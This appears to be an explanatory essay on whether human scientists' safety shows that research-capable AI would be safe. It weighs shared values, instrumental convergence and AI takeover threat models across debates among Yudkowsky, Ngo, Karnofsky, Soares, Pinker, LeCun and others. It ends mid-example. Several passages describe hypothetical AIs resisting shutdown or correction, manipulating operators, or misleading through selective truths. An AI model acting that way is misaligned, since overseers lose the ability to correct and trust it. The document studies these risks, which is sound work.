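# Do Safe Human Scientists Show That Research AI Can Be Safe? The Role of Shared Human Values

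## What the comparison with human scientists is meant to show

Human scientists frame hypotheses, plan experiments and sometimes make discoveries that change the world, yet almost none of them try to seize power over everyone else. The safe-scientist analogy is the argument that, given this record, an AI able to do research need not be dangerous. People offer it in the debate over AI alignment, where alignment means that an AI has the goals and constraints its makers intended and that these are safe for people. It is a response to the many researchers in that debate who expect an AI capable of serious science to be capable of overpowering its makers too, and to have reasons to do so if its goals differ from theirs.

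Written out, the inference has four premises.

1. Human scientists have research capability: they can carry out novel scientific work, including framing hypotheses and planning experiments.
2. Human scientists do not bring about catastrophe, and they rarely try to take power.
3. So research capability does not by itself make a mind dangerous.
4. An AI needs nothing for research that would make it more dangerous than a human scientist.

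Conclusion: an AI that can do research need not be dangerous.

The claim that scientists do not bring about catastrophe is true only if "catastrophe" means something like human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Scientists did build the atomic bomb, though they first checked that it would not ignite the atmosphere. The argument depends mostly on the premise about what an AI needs, and the record of human science cannot directly support that premise because it is about machines.

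"Need not be dangerous" is also ambiguous, and people draw three different conclusions from the analogy:

- (a) Research capability and safety can coexist.
- (b) Research capability makes danger no more likely.
- (c) A research AI would be safe without alignment work.

A single harmless scientist is enough to show that research capability and harmlessness can coexist, at least in humans. Showing that research capability makes danger no more likely would require comparing minds that have it with minds that lack it, other things being equal. Scientists and non-scientists are a poor sample for this because they are all human. The claim that nobody needs to do alignment work is stronger still, and would follow only if scientists' good conduct did not depend on whatever in them corresponds to alignment.

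### Who makes the comparison

Few writers set out the inference in full, and those who invoke scientists do so for different purposes. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio comes nearest to saying that a research AI could do without alignment work. In *AI Scientists*, he models his proposed system on "ideal non-experimental scientists". It would generate theories and never act on its own in the world. He argues that if it could benefit people that way, its builders would not have to solve the alignment problem first. He suggests that this would favour a ban on powerful systems that do act, the "executives" and "experimentalists", unless someone proves them safe. Unlike his idealised scientist, real scientists run experiments, compete for money and manage laboratories, and most of them do all this without causing harm. The safety of Bengio's design comes from preventing the system from acting,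 so his argument depends little on how safe human scientists have been.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* uses human researchers differently, in a thought experiment about 10,000 emulations (working software copies) of "the most competent and trustworthy researchers", running at ten times human speed. The essay suggests that they could do more alignment research in a few months than the field has done so far. That may be true, but the thought experiment assumes that the researchers are trustworthy. It illustrates what a safe research workforce could achieve but doesn't explain how anyone would get one.

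A looser version of the argument rests on track record. People have carried out many ambitious plans and none has killed everyone, so a mixed group of people and slightly smarter AIs, working under the usual scientific reviews and checks, should not be much more dangerous than science has been. This is close to the claim that research capability doesn't make danger more likely, as long as those reviews and checks are in place. It gives no reason to think a system is safe if it plans research and carries it out in an automated laboratory with nobody watching.

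### Why planning is the point in dispute

The comparison matters more because people disagree about whether the weakest AI that could do transformative research must already plan towards outcomes in the world.

Consequentialist planning is choosing actions by their predicted effect on an outcome, and finding new routes when one is blocked. The term describes how agents choose, whereas consequentialism in ethics is a theory of how they should choose. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very different goals give reasons to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. A planner with the goal of curing a disease and one with the goal of building telescopes can both use money and computers, and neither can achieve its goal if somebody switches it off. A capable planner with the wrong goal therefore has reasons to resist the people in charge of it, even without malice.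 If useful research needs little planning of this kind, there may be a period of AI development in which systems do great work and pose small risk. If it needs a lot, there is no such period, and safety depends entirely on the systems' goals.

By late 2026, the question is partly practical. AI systems have produced mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and in 2025 OpenAI announced a goal of having an automated, intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026.

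Both sides draw on the fact that human brains can do astrophysics and category theory, although our ancestors evolved under no selection pressure to do either. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, has long warned of catastrophe from AI. Its post *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) takes this fact about brains as a sign of general intelligence, an ability that reaches far beyond the tasks that shaped it. The post expects an artificial general intelligence (AGI) capable of science to surpass people immediately or very quickly, but allows that someone could in principle build a narrow system that matched a good human scientist in one field without the machinery for general human-level reasoning. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had earlier used the same fact to argue in the opposite direction.

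### Ngo and Yudkowsky on theorems, science and plans

Ngo did so in a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, held over the chat service Discord on 5 and 8 September 2021. Nate Soares of MIRI moderated. Yudkowsky expected that whoever first built AGI would have to use it for some feat large enough to stop others from building a lethal version, and he judged each kind of "safe" research AI partly by whether it could do that.

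Ngo and Yudkowsky began with mathematics. Ngo imagined an AI that learns to prove theorems by solving problems another system sets for it, and thought it could go far beyond human level without any goals about the real world. He cited GPT-3, then the best-known language model, as a system that could do a fair amount of reasoning without doing much to pursue goals. Yudkowsky replied that people underestimate how much proving theorems has in common with chipping handaxes and manipulating other humans, because they do not know what mental machinery these activities share. He said that human mathematics is full of goals, since a mathematician proves one result on the way to another. But he conceded that his model of intelligence did not rule out a shallow mathematician that memorised a huge number of proof patterns and searched very deeply. He thought a superhuman theorem-prover that was not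 an agent would plausibly be much easier to build than the other systems under discussion, but he knew of no theorem whose proof would save the world.

Science was harder, and Yudkowsky asked Ngo to guess why. Ngo suggested that people have to read and judge a scientific result, whereas a machine can check a proof. Yudkowsky agreed that this was one factor and added that an AI doing science has to form hypotheses about the real world and therefore model it, which a theorem-prover might not do. On many readings of "doing science", the AI must also design experiments, which means searching for a set-up whose results will distinguish between hypotheses, and that search is already a form of planning. Yudkowsky considered a system that only studied observations it had no part in producing "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science", but objected that no world-saving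 act needed only that ability. Bengio's non-experimental scientist would be roughly as dangerous as such a system.

Ngo thought all this comes in degrees. He said that a file of results from a particle collider differs greatly from the sights and sounds that reach a body moving through the world, and that good science needs far less causal influence than running a company. He imagined an agent that learned to run experiments over hours or days and understood the data very well, but lost track of what it was doing over a month because it had never been trained to work that long. Yudkowsky answered that the amount of influence mattered less than the abilities needed to exert any. He said that making one mRNA vaccine in the sixteenth century would have been nearly as hard as making a hundred million.

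Yudkowsky compared this to driving cars. It is very hard to build a system that drives red cars well without also bringing it close to being able to drive blue ones, because the two tasks have so much in common. In the same way, he thought, a system good enough at difficult science is by default close to being good at dangerous things, even if it never does any of them in training. He included "by default" because one could in principle build a system that can't drive blue cars, but gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network step by step, is unlikely to find that system first.

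Yudkowsky's driving comparison is about ability, and he allowed for a driver that *can* drive blue cars but refuses to. A human scientist is much more like that driver, since plenty of chemists could make a poison but don't. So if he is right about shared abilities, the safe-scientist analogy can't support the hope that research skill might come without the skill to do harm. It still shows that some minds have both skills and use only one, so we then need to explain where the refusal comes from.

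Ngo himself brought up human scientists after he and Yudkowsky agreed to discuss an AI at Einstein's level. Human brains, he said, "have been optimised very little for doing science". He concluded that an AI as good as Einstein at science should be considerably easier to build than one that good at taking over the world, because taking over the world resembles things people did evolve to do. Elsewhere in the debate he attributed much of the human appetite for power to evolved drives. Yudkowsky agreed that the remark about brains was literally true in a broad sense. But he thought Ngo would overestimate how far an AI's scientific ability could be pushed without it also becoming good at taking over the world, until Ngo knew what the two abilities had in common. Three days later Yudkowsky made the point in terms of evolution. Nobody's ancestors had more children because they built nuclear power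 plants, but selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals still produced brains that build them.

Both can be right about the history. Ngo's remark supports the claim that, as AI improves, it may become capable of science before it becomes capable of conquest, but a further argument is needed to show that the gap is wide enough to be useful. The remark is also in tension with the safe-scientist analogy, because if people do science with a general ability that evolved for other purposes, a human scientist is a poor model of an AI with research skill and little else.

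On 8 September, Ngo proposed a system that takes a hypothetical situation and a goal and writes a plan, without trying to bring about any outcome itself. He described such a system as doing consequentialist reasoning without being a consequentialist. Yudkowsky said this was a coherent thing to want and somewhat less dangerous, but very close in design to the dangerous version, because giving the planner the actual world as its hypothetical would make it dangerous without any internal change. Ngo then asked whether training could shift a system so that it spent 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that an AI that designs nanotechnology and gives 1% of its thinking to killing its operators is lethal.

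Soares later restated the argument without relying on how the planner works internally. Suppose a plan would make whoever follows it rich in a wide range of circumstances, whatever competitors do. The plan must then contain ways of correcting course, which make it powerful regardless of where it came from. Its power does not determine its goal. Soares guessed that Ngo might accept all of this but reject the next step, the claim that only plans of this kind are strong enough to save the world. That step seems to be the crux of the disagreement. Ngo wanted to know how much good research systems well short of that level could produce, Yudkowsky thought it would not be enough, and neither persuaded the other.

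### The argument from novel obstacles

The debate left Yudkowsky's central claim partly as an intuition, which he said he had trouble conveying. Barnett and Gillen (2024) try to derive it from the nature of research in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, a later MIRI report that presents their own views and not the institute's. They consider AIs that replace human researchers on projects on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project, or that speed up the work dramatically, for instance thirtyfold. They exclude small jobs because they think an AI that writes relatively simple code can easily be both useful and safe.

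Large research projects have two features that matter for the argument. The first is that people can describe success only by its outcome. Nobody can write out the steps that cure cancer the way they could write out a cake recipe, but they can say what a cured patient looks like. The second is that the obstacles are new, varied and impossible to list beforehand. A key instrument gives odd readings, a supplier's steel turns out to be bad, or a line of theory collapses and the team has to learn a different branch of mathematics. An AI cannot have memorised an answer to each of these, and working out a response when an obstacle turns up takes less computation than working out responses to all possible obstacles in advance. So an AI that succeeds must have some way of recognising which actions lead to the outcome, and of finding others when those fail. Barnett and Gillen then argue by induction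 that a system that has overcome a hundred obstacles on the way to a goal can probably overcome another of roughly the same kind. On this reasoning, human attempts to stop or redirect the system could be further obstacles.

They call the result approximate consequentialism and define it by behaviour. "Approximate" means that a system can plan imperfectly or sometimes give up and still qualify. A walking robot, for example, may recover from a gentle push but not from a fall.

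The report separates outcome goals from constraints on action, and gives each a formal definition. With the variables in words, an outcome goal satisfies

MI(early actions; goal achieved | later state of the world) ≤ ε

Here MI is mutual information, a measure of how much one learns about one quantity by observing another, and ε is a small number. Once an observer knows how the world turned out, news of the actions that led there adds almost nothing about whether the agent achieved its goal. A constraint works the other way round:

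MI(later state of the world; constraint kept | early actions and states) ≤ ε

Once the observer knows what the agent did and in what situation, later events reveal almost nothing more about whether it kept the constraint. "Remove every cancer cell and leave the patient unharmed" is an outcome goal, while "Always follow this procedure" and a plain prohibition on killing are constraints. Most real tasks combine the two, as in chess, where a player aims for checkmate using only legal moves.

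A safe research AI would ideally have constraints, and Barnett and Gillen do not rule this out. But they think simple constraints fail when a system searches for routes to its goal. For example, a system forbidden to state falsehoods can still mislead by choosing which truths to tell. Constraints that hold up better, such as a ban on manipulating someone, tend to refer to outcomes (whether the person ends up with fewer true beliefs), which makes them hard to specify.

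An obvious objection is that science might be more like chess. Training could select outputs for their scientific merit, regardless of what happens once people use them, and a system could design a fusion rocket from general principles without trying to get one built. The reply is that designers know how to define success without mentioning the future in just a few fields, such as mathematics, where a proof is either correct or not. Nobody knows how to define a cure except by what happens to patients, and simulations are not yet good enough to design a fusion rocket without building and testing things. This reply is convincing for experimental science but much less so for mathematics and theory. Yudkowsky drew a similar line in 2021.

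Even where the argument works, it shows only that an AI capable of such research would plan. To conclude that it would cause a catastrophe, Barnett and Gillen also need its goal to be wrong, and they need instrumental convergence, which would put a planner with the wrong goal in competition with people for resources and control. They support the claim about goals with a separate argument, that current training shapes an AI through its outward behaviour and so leaves its goals badly underspecified. They call an AI misaligned when its behaviour is best described by goals and constraints other than those its creators intended, and they explicitly say that a powerful AI could be aligned or safely constrained. They also count humans as approximate consequentialists, who often give up but plan well enough to have radically reshaped the world. On their account, then, a human scientist is also a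 planner, whose goals and constraints happen to be compatible with other people's survival.

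## The reply that scientists are safe because of their values

A common answer to the safe-scientist analogy is that scientists are safe because of what they care about. Almost all of them grew up among people they loved, and they would be horrified to learn that their work was about to kill those people. An AI could be just as good at research and have no such feelings. This shared-values reply accepts what the analogy claims about human scientists and disputes only what follows from it:

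1. Every scientist anyone has observed has research capability, and every one of them also has a human brain and a human upbringing.
2. A human brain and upbringing usually produce prosocial values, meaning motives to help others, avoid harming them and keep shared norms, held for their own sake.
3. Those values may be why scientists do not cause catastrophes.
4. An AI may have research capability without those values.
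5. So the record of human scientists cannot show that research capability alone is safe.

Someone who makes this reply claims only that values may keep scientists harmless and that an AI may lack those values. They don't have to prove that values have this effect, because it is enough that nobody has ruled it out. Laws, colleagues and a lack of means may also help restrain scientists, and an AI may not face those limits either. Philosophers call this kind of objection an undercutting defeater because it removes the support for a conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false.

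### Confounding, with an example in numbers

The problem with the analogy is confounding. A third factor accompanies the supposed cause and also affects the outcome, so nobody can tell which of the two is responsible. Suppose a survey finds more lung cancer among coffee drinkers, who also smoke more than other people. A researcher could test whether coffee does any harm by comparing lifelong non-smokers who drink coffee with those who don't.

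Testing whether scientists are safe because of their values would require comparing them with capable researchers who have nothing like human values. The data include no such researchers, because all scientists have human brains. People do differ in how much they care about others, and some successful scientists have probably cared very little. But a callous scientist still has a human brain, needs other people and fears prison, so their good conduct is weak evidence about how a mind with none of these traits would behave.

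An example with made-up numbers shows how little the record can tell us. Suppose a researcher with human values has a probability of 0.001 of causing a catastrophe over a career, and an equally able researcher without them has a probability of u. Let q be the probability that a particular AI has human values. The AI could have human values and cause a catastrophe anyway, which has probability 0.001 × q, or it could lack them and cause one, which has probability u × (1 − q). These cases exclude each other, so the AI's total risk is their sum:

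AI's risk = 0.001q + u(1 − q)

The formula treats the AI as working under the same outside limits as a human scientist, which is generous to the analogy.

Now take a record of n researchers, all with human values, of whom k caused catastrophes. If their careers are independent, the probability of that exact record is

0.001^k × 0.999^(n − k)

The probability of the record does not depend on u, because nobody in the record lacked human values. For 1,000 researchers and no catastrophes, it is about 0.37 whether u is 0.01 or 0.9. By Bayes' theorem, evidence multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under each. Here the ratio is 1 however many human scientists the record includes, so a person who thought the two values of u equally likely before looking at the record should still think so afterwards.

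Millions of scientists have lived and humanity still exists, so the true figure for researchers with human values must be far below 0.001. But that figure does not limit u.

Even a few cases of the right kind would be strong evidence. If one researcher without human values finished a career harmlessly, that would favour u = 0.01 over u = 0.9 by about ten to one (0.99 to 0.1). Ten independent cases would favour it by about nine billion to one. Ten copies of the same AI would not count as ten independent cases, because they would share whatever made the first one harmless.

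The AI's risk for several values of q comes out as follows:

| Probability q that the AI has human values | Risk if u = 0.01 | Risk if u = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.9000 |
| 0.5 | 0.0055 | 0.4505 |
| 0.9 | 0.0019 | 0.0909 |
| 0.99 | 0.0011 | 0.0100 |
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

If u is 0.9, an AI that is 99% likely to have human values is still about ten times as dangerous as a human researcher. To keep the AI's risk within twice the human researcher's, q must be at least about 99.9%. If u is 0.01, a q of about 89% is enough to meet the same limit.

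The formula can also be written as 0.001 + (1 − q)(u − 0.001), which separates the human risk from the risk the AI adds. The added risk is small if q is close to 1, meaning the AI almost certainly has human values, or if u is close to 0.001, meaning a researcher without human values is about as safe as one with them. Anyone arguing that research AI is safe has to argue for one of these conditions, and the history of science doesn't measure q or u.

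The value of u need not be close to 1, because it is an average over very different minds, from an obedient tool to a planner that is indifferent to people. The essay *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* suggests that AIs with alien motivations might still be reliable enough for real use, even in situations unlike their training. But it also calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with such motivations to turn down chances to gain power. A cautious reader could therefore put u well below 0.9 and still consider it far too high.

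### "The human engine"

Yudkowsky made a version of the shared-values reply in a comment on the published log of his 2021 debate with Ngo. A reader had used "outcome pump" to mean anything that reliably brings about a particular outcome, and asked whether every outcome pump must be a planner, since fires and black holes seem to be exceptions. Yudkowsky told the reader to set planners aside and think about powerful outcome pumps in general, much as a physicist can understand work before understanding any particular engine.

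He then addressed an objection he said he often heard, that a human of a particular intelligence, in a complicated situation, once did this kind of work without the predicted bad result. In that case, he wrote, "you have to look at the human engine and its circumstances" to see why the work could go so narrowly right. He added that more general outcome pumps, with "their dice re-rolled", would not repeat the result.

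His "circumstances" include more than values, since a scientist also has limited means and watchful colleagues. He also claimed more than the confounding argument supports. Confounding means only that we can't tell from human cases whether a different mind would be safe. To conclude that it would be unsafe, he would need a reason to think that safe arrangements are rare among minds able to do the work, and his comment doesn't include one.

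The reader answered that physics may have developed in the opposite order, with people arriving at the concept of work by thinking about many actual engines. Starting from actual examples seems right for this problem too. If human scientists do research safely, learning how they do it is a sensible step towards judging how easily another kind of mind could do the same.

### Which conclusions survive

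The shared-values reply is consistent with the claim that research capability and safety can coexist, and it offers an explanation of how they can.

If scientists are safe because of their values, their record does not support the claim that a research AI would be safe without alignment work. Scientists already have the values that alignment work is meant to supply, so their record is not evidence about a mind that lacks them. A research AI might still turn out safe without that work, for example if training on human writing happened to produce human values, but the evidence for this would have to come from studying AIs. The objection does not apply to Bengio's proposal, which never relied on the good conduct of scientists.

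The claim that research capability makes danger no more likely holds only in part. Comparing scientists with other people shows little sign that learning physics makes a decent person want to rule the world. This gives some support to the narrower claim that research capability adds little danger in a mind that already has human values. The atomic bomb is a reason for caution about even this claim, because scientists with human values built it.

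The record of human scientists is no evidence that minds without human values are safe. A pocket calculator has no values and is harmless because it can do almost nothing. In terms of the example, u is near zero for a calculator and may rise with ability. Instrumental convergence is a reason to expect this rise, because a more capable planner can make better use of the same means. We cannot learn from human scientists how steeply u rises.

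### Does the reply beg the question?

A defender of the analogy could object that this reply assumes AIs will lack human values, which is the point in dispute. If AIs pick up human values along with human skills, then scientists are a good guide to them after all.

The complaint fails against the cautious form of the reply, on which an AI *may* lack human values. This form requires only that q be unknown, not that it be low. The burden of proof then falls on whoever offers scientists as grounds for reassurance. If they simply assume that q is close to 1, they are assuming that the AI is aligned with people, and the reply's criticism of them is correct.

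But people also make a bolder reply, that an AI *will* lack human values and will therefore be dangerous. Unlike the cautious reply, this one needs independent evidence, and it is easy to move from one to the other without noticing. Barnett and Gillen argue for the bolder reply. They say that training on outward behaviour leaves an AI's goals underspecified, and add that novel science requires an AI to learn new facts and skills as it works. Its abilities therefore change over time, and it moves away from the conditions under which its makers trained it.

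Existing systems provide some evidence against a low q. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned", apparently meaning with people's interests in general. The essay compares Claude 3 Opus, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, with a median human by their coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what each would want after learning more and thinking for longer. It leans towards Claude but calls the choice close. This is one person's judgement, and that person is still "very worried" about future systems. Still, it makes a low q hard to treat as obvious, and anyone who asserts one for future research AIs should explain what would go wrong between now and then.

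### Karnofsky and Soares on copying a researcher

Soares has tried to give such an account for what ought to be an easy case, an AI trained to imitate a human researcher. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, describes the attempt in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023), a summary of their debate that Soares reviewed in full.

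They agreed that an AI is dangerous if it is powerful enough to disempower humanity, aims at the usual instrumental goals (resources, open options, not being switched off), and does not reliably avoid "pretty obviously unintended/dangerous actions", such as designing and releasing a bioweapon. Avoiding such actions is less demanding than sharing all of our values, but Karnofsky said he could not write down a rule for it, because making a chemical that is both poisonous and useful may be fine in one situation and terrible in another.

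Karnofsky then proposed a training method that he considered simple and unusually safe, though not realistic. Developers would train a model with about a thousand times as many parameters as GPT-3 to predict text, which he assumed would make it able to stand in for the best alignment researchers. They would then use a small amount of reinforcement learning (training by reward), perhaps ten episodes, to make it act exactly as one particular researcher, Alice, would. The method avoids rewarding the AI for ambitious results. Both men thought such rewards would push it towards instrumental goals and teach it to avoid only the misdeeds its overseers could catch. Karnofsky would think that humanity might simply get lucky if the method had at least a 20% chance of producing a safe and powerful AI, and that safety needed some large advance if the chance was 10% or less.

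Both agreed that a perfect imitation of Alice would be safe. Like everyone, Alice pursues instrumental goals to some extent, but she is very good at avoiding atrocities, and a perfect copy would have both traits. So they both accepted the central idea of the shared-values reply, that a copied researcher is safe if the copy includes whatever makes the original safe. In the example, perfect imitation sets q to 1. They disagreed about which parts of Alice an imperfect copy would learn first.

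#### What research requires

Soares thinks important research needs habits of mind that are dangerous in themselves. Suppose a team has worked out what ten neurons in a network do. A shallow imitator could analyse a thousand more in the same way, but it would then find little guidance in anyone's plan on what to do next. Soares thinks the habits that help at that point include building a full picture of the problem, gaining options, clearing obstacles, and asking what one is trying to do and why. Karnofsky calls this last habit reflection, and he partly sympathises with the worry that refocusing a research agenda to fit one's larger goals is hard to separate from revising those goals.

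On this view, an AI that learns to predict Alice at the frontier of research will fail to make progress if it lacks her habits of reflecting and removing obstacles. It might decode the first neuron again, or write at length about the work so far without getting closer to the next step. If it has learned those habits, it can do the research, but it will keep using them after training ends, possibly to pursue goals that nobody intended.

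#### Why restraint may come later

Soares also expects the AI to learn these habits long before it learns Alice's restraint. Human writing is full of people gathering resources and getting around obstacles, and those habits work almost anywhere. Far less of it shows exactly why a person refrains from doing something terrible.

Suppose the AI has to predict whether Alice would murder someone to gain resources for her research if she could do it undetected. It should predict that she would not. But an Alice who secretly wanted to conquer the world and turn it into paperclips would not murder people for their money either, because in her actual circumstances that would be a bad plan. So the AI can ascribe the wrong goal to Alice and still predict her correctly. The problem from the worked example also arises in the training data, because decent behaviour in ordinary life is about as likely from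 a person who cares as from one who is biding her time. In Soares's deliberately crude illustration of where this might lead, an AI that is slightly bad at philosophy might conclude that Alice is selfish at heart and would hide a back door in the "aligned" AI if she could.

The tie is less exact here than in the worked example. Text includes diaries, confessions and stories of people who made sacrifices that nobody would discover, and these are more likely if people really care. It is unclear how much this material would help an AI in situations far outside its training. Soares thinks mistakes in restraint will last longer than mistakes in the instrumental habits, because an AI can notice that it is failing to gain power or options and correct itself, while nothing similar corrects a flawed version of Alice's decency.

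#### Where they part

Karnofsky doubts both halves of the argument. He thinks a realistic amount of training might be enough to teach an AI not to do anything egregiously awful. He also thinks an AI could do alignment research of any quality while being dumb in many ways and not especially reflective. He suspects the disagreement about research matters more. If he agreed with Soares about what such research requires, he would expect a research AI to move so far from its training that it would be much less likely to keep avoiding egregiously awful acts.

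Human scientists are useful evidence on that narrower point. One commenter objected that few top scientists are crazy and that few seem to have done a huge amount of philosophy. Even one great scientist who never questioned her deepest goals shows that some major discoveries don't require such questioning. This is a claim about research, so it doesn't depend on what u is. Soares's claim, however, is about a longer run of discovery than one career. He answers that most people don't invent enough to matter on the scale he has in mind, and that societies which do a great deal of radically new thinking tend to go through large cultural changes.

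Soares was about 85% confident in his view. Karnofsky could imagine someone who had thought about it in more detail reaching 70%. Soares said his confidence came from playing a game against himself. One player proposes a way for the AI to go wrong after training, the other names training data that would have corrected that fault, and they continue until one of them has to suppose something far-fetched. He admitted that it is hard to agree on which player's suppositions are more far-fetched, since the players make everything up. Karnofsky relied on his own sense of how creative work happens and on conversations with machine-learning researchers who, he believed, had understood the intuition and rejected it. He said he was very unsure of that belief. Neither man had evidence that should change a neutral reader's mind much.

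A later review posted beneath the discussion finds no decisive case on either side, but it raises a problem for any plan to copy scientists. Karnofsky seems to hope that the imitation will be imperfect, since a truly accurate copy of a person would include what that person would do in extreme situations that have never arisen. The reviewer thinks plenty of people would abuse unlimited power. So it isn't clear that an imitation could be accurate enough to be useful without also being accurate enough to be dangerous.

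Karnofsky proposed observations that could settle part of the dispute. In his view, Soares should change his mind if AIs trained by roughly the methods of early 2023 did really useful alignment research while still seeming silly in many other ways, and humanity had survived. He suggested that the research would be useful enough if an AI was in some sense the top contributor to a paper about as impressive as the weaker ones on a list of well-regarded alignment work. Karnofsky would move towards Soares's view if AIs were often lead authors of work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* and nothing comparable appeared in alignment. Soares welcomed the attempt to be explicit but doubted that the results would be clear, because people have often had high hopes for alignment research that he considers hopeless. Karnofsky could not devise a similar test for restraint because,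 as he understands Soares, the part that is hard to learn matters only in situations unlike anything in training.

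## The counter that evolution also gave people their ambition

Evolution and upbringing gave people rivalry, greed and a desire to be in charge, as well as the good traits that the shared-values reply relies on. Everyone who has ever tried to conquer the world was human. A mind without human kindness might lack human ambition too, and then it might have no motive to harm anyone. This counter is a reason to think that u, the risk from an able researcher without human values in the earlier numerical example, is low.

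Ngo held a version of this view in his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky. He said that emotions and reward signals with deep evolutionary roots drive people to pursue goals, and that without them "we'd be much safer but not that much worse at pattern recognition". He gave three reasons why evolution made human brains good at seeking power. Our ancestors had to keep a body alive in a harsh environment, their societies rewarded people who gained power, and genes carry so little knowledge that each child has to learn about the world from scratch. Ngo thought that training a neural network on mathematics or science would push it towards seeking power much less.

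Yudkowsky accepted much of this history but denied that people want to take over the world only because doing so resembles what they evolved to do. Ngo conceded the point. Yudkowsky replied that removing five reasons for things to go wrong doesn't help much if two harder ones remain. So the counter succeeds only if evolved drives are the main source of danger, or if the remaining sources are easy to manage.

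### Intelligence without a wish to dominate

The best-known defenders of the counter are the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Pinker traced despots and serial killers to natural selection acting on "testosterone-sensitive circuits in a certain species of primate". He found it telling that few people who predict disaster imagine an AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems and with no desire to dominate anyone. He gave the general argument in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Intelligence, he argued, is the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal comes from somewhere else. Human reasoning happens to come with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources because natural selection is competitive, but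 a designed system needn't have those goals.

LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made much the same case in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, published in September 2019. They compared intelligence to horns, which help an animal win fights but do not make it want to fight. They cited other intelligent animals as evidence. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight over access to females. Orangutans mostly live alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun concluded that the urge to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

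The animals do show that intelligence and dominance don't always go together, and few people who worry about AI would deny it. But the article's subtitle also claims that AI never needed to evolve and "so" did not develop a survival instinct. The AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, pointed out that this doesn't follow, because even if evolution produces a survival instinct, other things might too. Turner did credit Zador and LeCun with one good question: since people choose an AI's objective, why must that objective favour gaining power?

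In 2021, Jaan Tallinn, who was following Ngo and Yudkowsky's debate, suggested that differences between men and women might be evidence that power-seeking is an evolved trait. Yudkowsky answered that men may seek power for "nonsmart reasons", but that men and women who are smart enough follow the same reasoning. If he is right, an AI could reason its way to seeking power without having evolved a drive for it.

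Pinker also argues that stories in which an AI told to make paper clips turns the whole universe into them are self-refuting. They require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and an AI that can rearrange matter but can't work out what its makers meant. It's reasonable to bet that engineers would be more cautious than that. But his point about the AI conflicts with his own distinction, because if being smart is different from wanting something, an AI can understand exactly what its makers meant and not want to do it. Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complained that he was still attacking the idea of an "alpha-male lust for domination" and seemed not to know about instrumental convergence.

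The danger Yudkowsky usually describes involves no such lust. He has compared people to ants whose heap lies where builders, who have nothing against ants, want to put up a skyscraper. He made the comparison in an interview that Newport criticises in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* for sloppy thinking and hyperbole.

### Domestication and natural selection

Some people doubt the premise that AI has no evolutionary history. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that competition between companies and between armed forces will subject AIs to natural selection. He says selection requires only variation, differences in success, and a way to pass on the traits that led to success. He expects selfish AIs because selection tends to produce selfish creatures.

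In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet those three conditions, but they think the conditions are too weak to support the conclusion. Selection can be more or less Darwinian. In the standard biological case, blind variation produces many small changes, and offspring inherit traits from a few parents. AI developers, by contrast, copy ideas from unrelated systems, sometimes redesign a system from scratch, and have some idea of what a change will do before they make it. Boudry and Friederich consider this closer to domestication, in which people choose the traits they want, which could include docility. They do agree with Hendrycks that AIs could be a grave danger if they went "feral", reproducing without human supervision and competing to survive.

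Boudry makes the argument more plainly in *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, published by Human Progress. Breeders put down dogs that attacked people, or kept them from breeding, and most breeds are now friendly. Boudry defines an animal as domesticated when people control its reproduction. By that test AI is thoroughly domesticated, because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by outcompeting rivals in the wild. He admits that domestication has limits, since cattle and pigs still resist slaughter after thousands of years of breeding. He wants AI developers to do better and build systems that have no self-preservation instinct and never resist being switched off or reprogrammed. Alignment researchers call this corrigibility, a willingness to let the people responsible correct, change or shut down the system.

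The argument is a good answer to Hendrycks, but it is less reassuring about research AI. Boudry quotes a passage in which Darwin contrasts the breeder, who "can act only on external and visible characters", with nature, which acts on every internal organ. Darwin was praising natural selection, but the contrast also describes a weakness of domestication. AI developers, too, can select only against the resistance they see. Breeders also get the traits they select for, and a company that keeps whichever system finishes the most difficult projects is selecting for persistence and resourcefulness, even if it also selects against rudeness.

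Human ambition could also come from the people who work with AI. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future* says that AI may have no intrinsic desire to dominate, but that people certainly do and could bring it to a partnership with machines. If a company automated its research, its human owner would then still supply plenty of ambition. This is a serious worry about owners, but it doesn't settle what the AI would do by itself.

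Boudry and Friederich explicitly exclude instrumental convergence from the scope of their paper. They therefore argue against only one source of dangerous motives, natural selection, and a reader could accept their whole argument and still expect a carefully bred AI to resist interruption.

### A research system with a plain goal

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave an example of this in a Facebook discussion of Zador and LeCun's article, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. In his toy model, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The robot's best policy is to press the button, even though it has no hatred or survival instinct.

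A research system makes it easier to see where the incentive comes from. Suppose a system tests materials for solar cells, one a day for up to 100 days, and plans so as to have the highest possible measured score on record when the project ends. Each test independently gives a score between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The best of n scores then has an expected value of

n / (n + 1)

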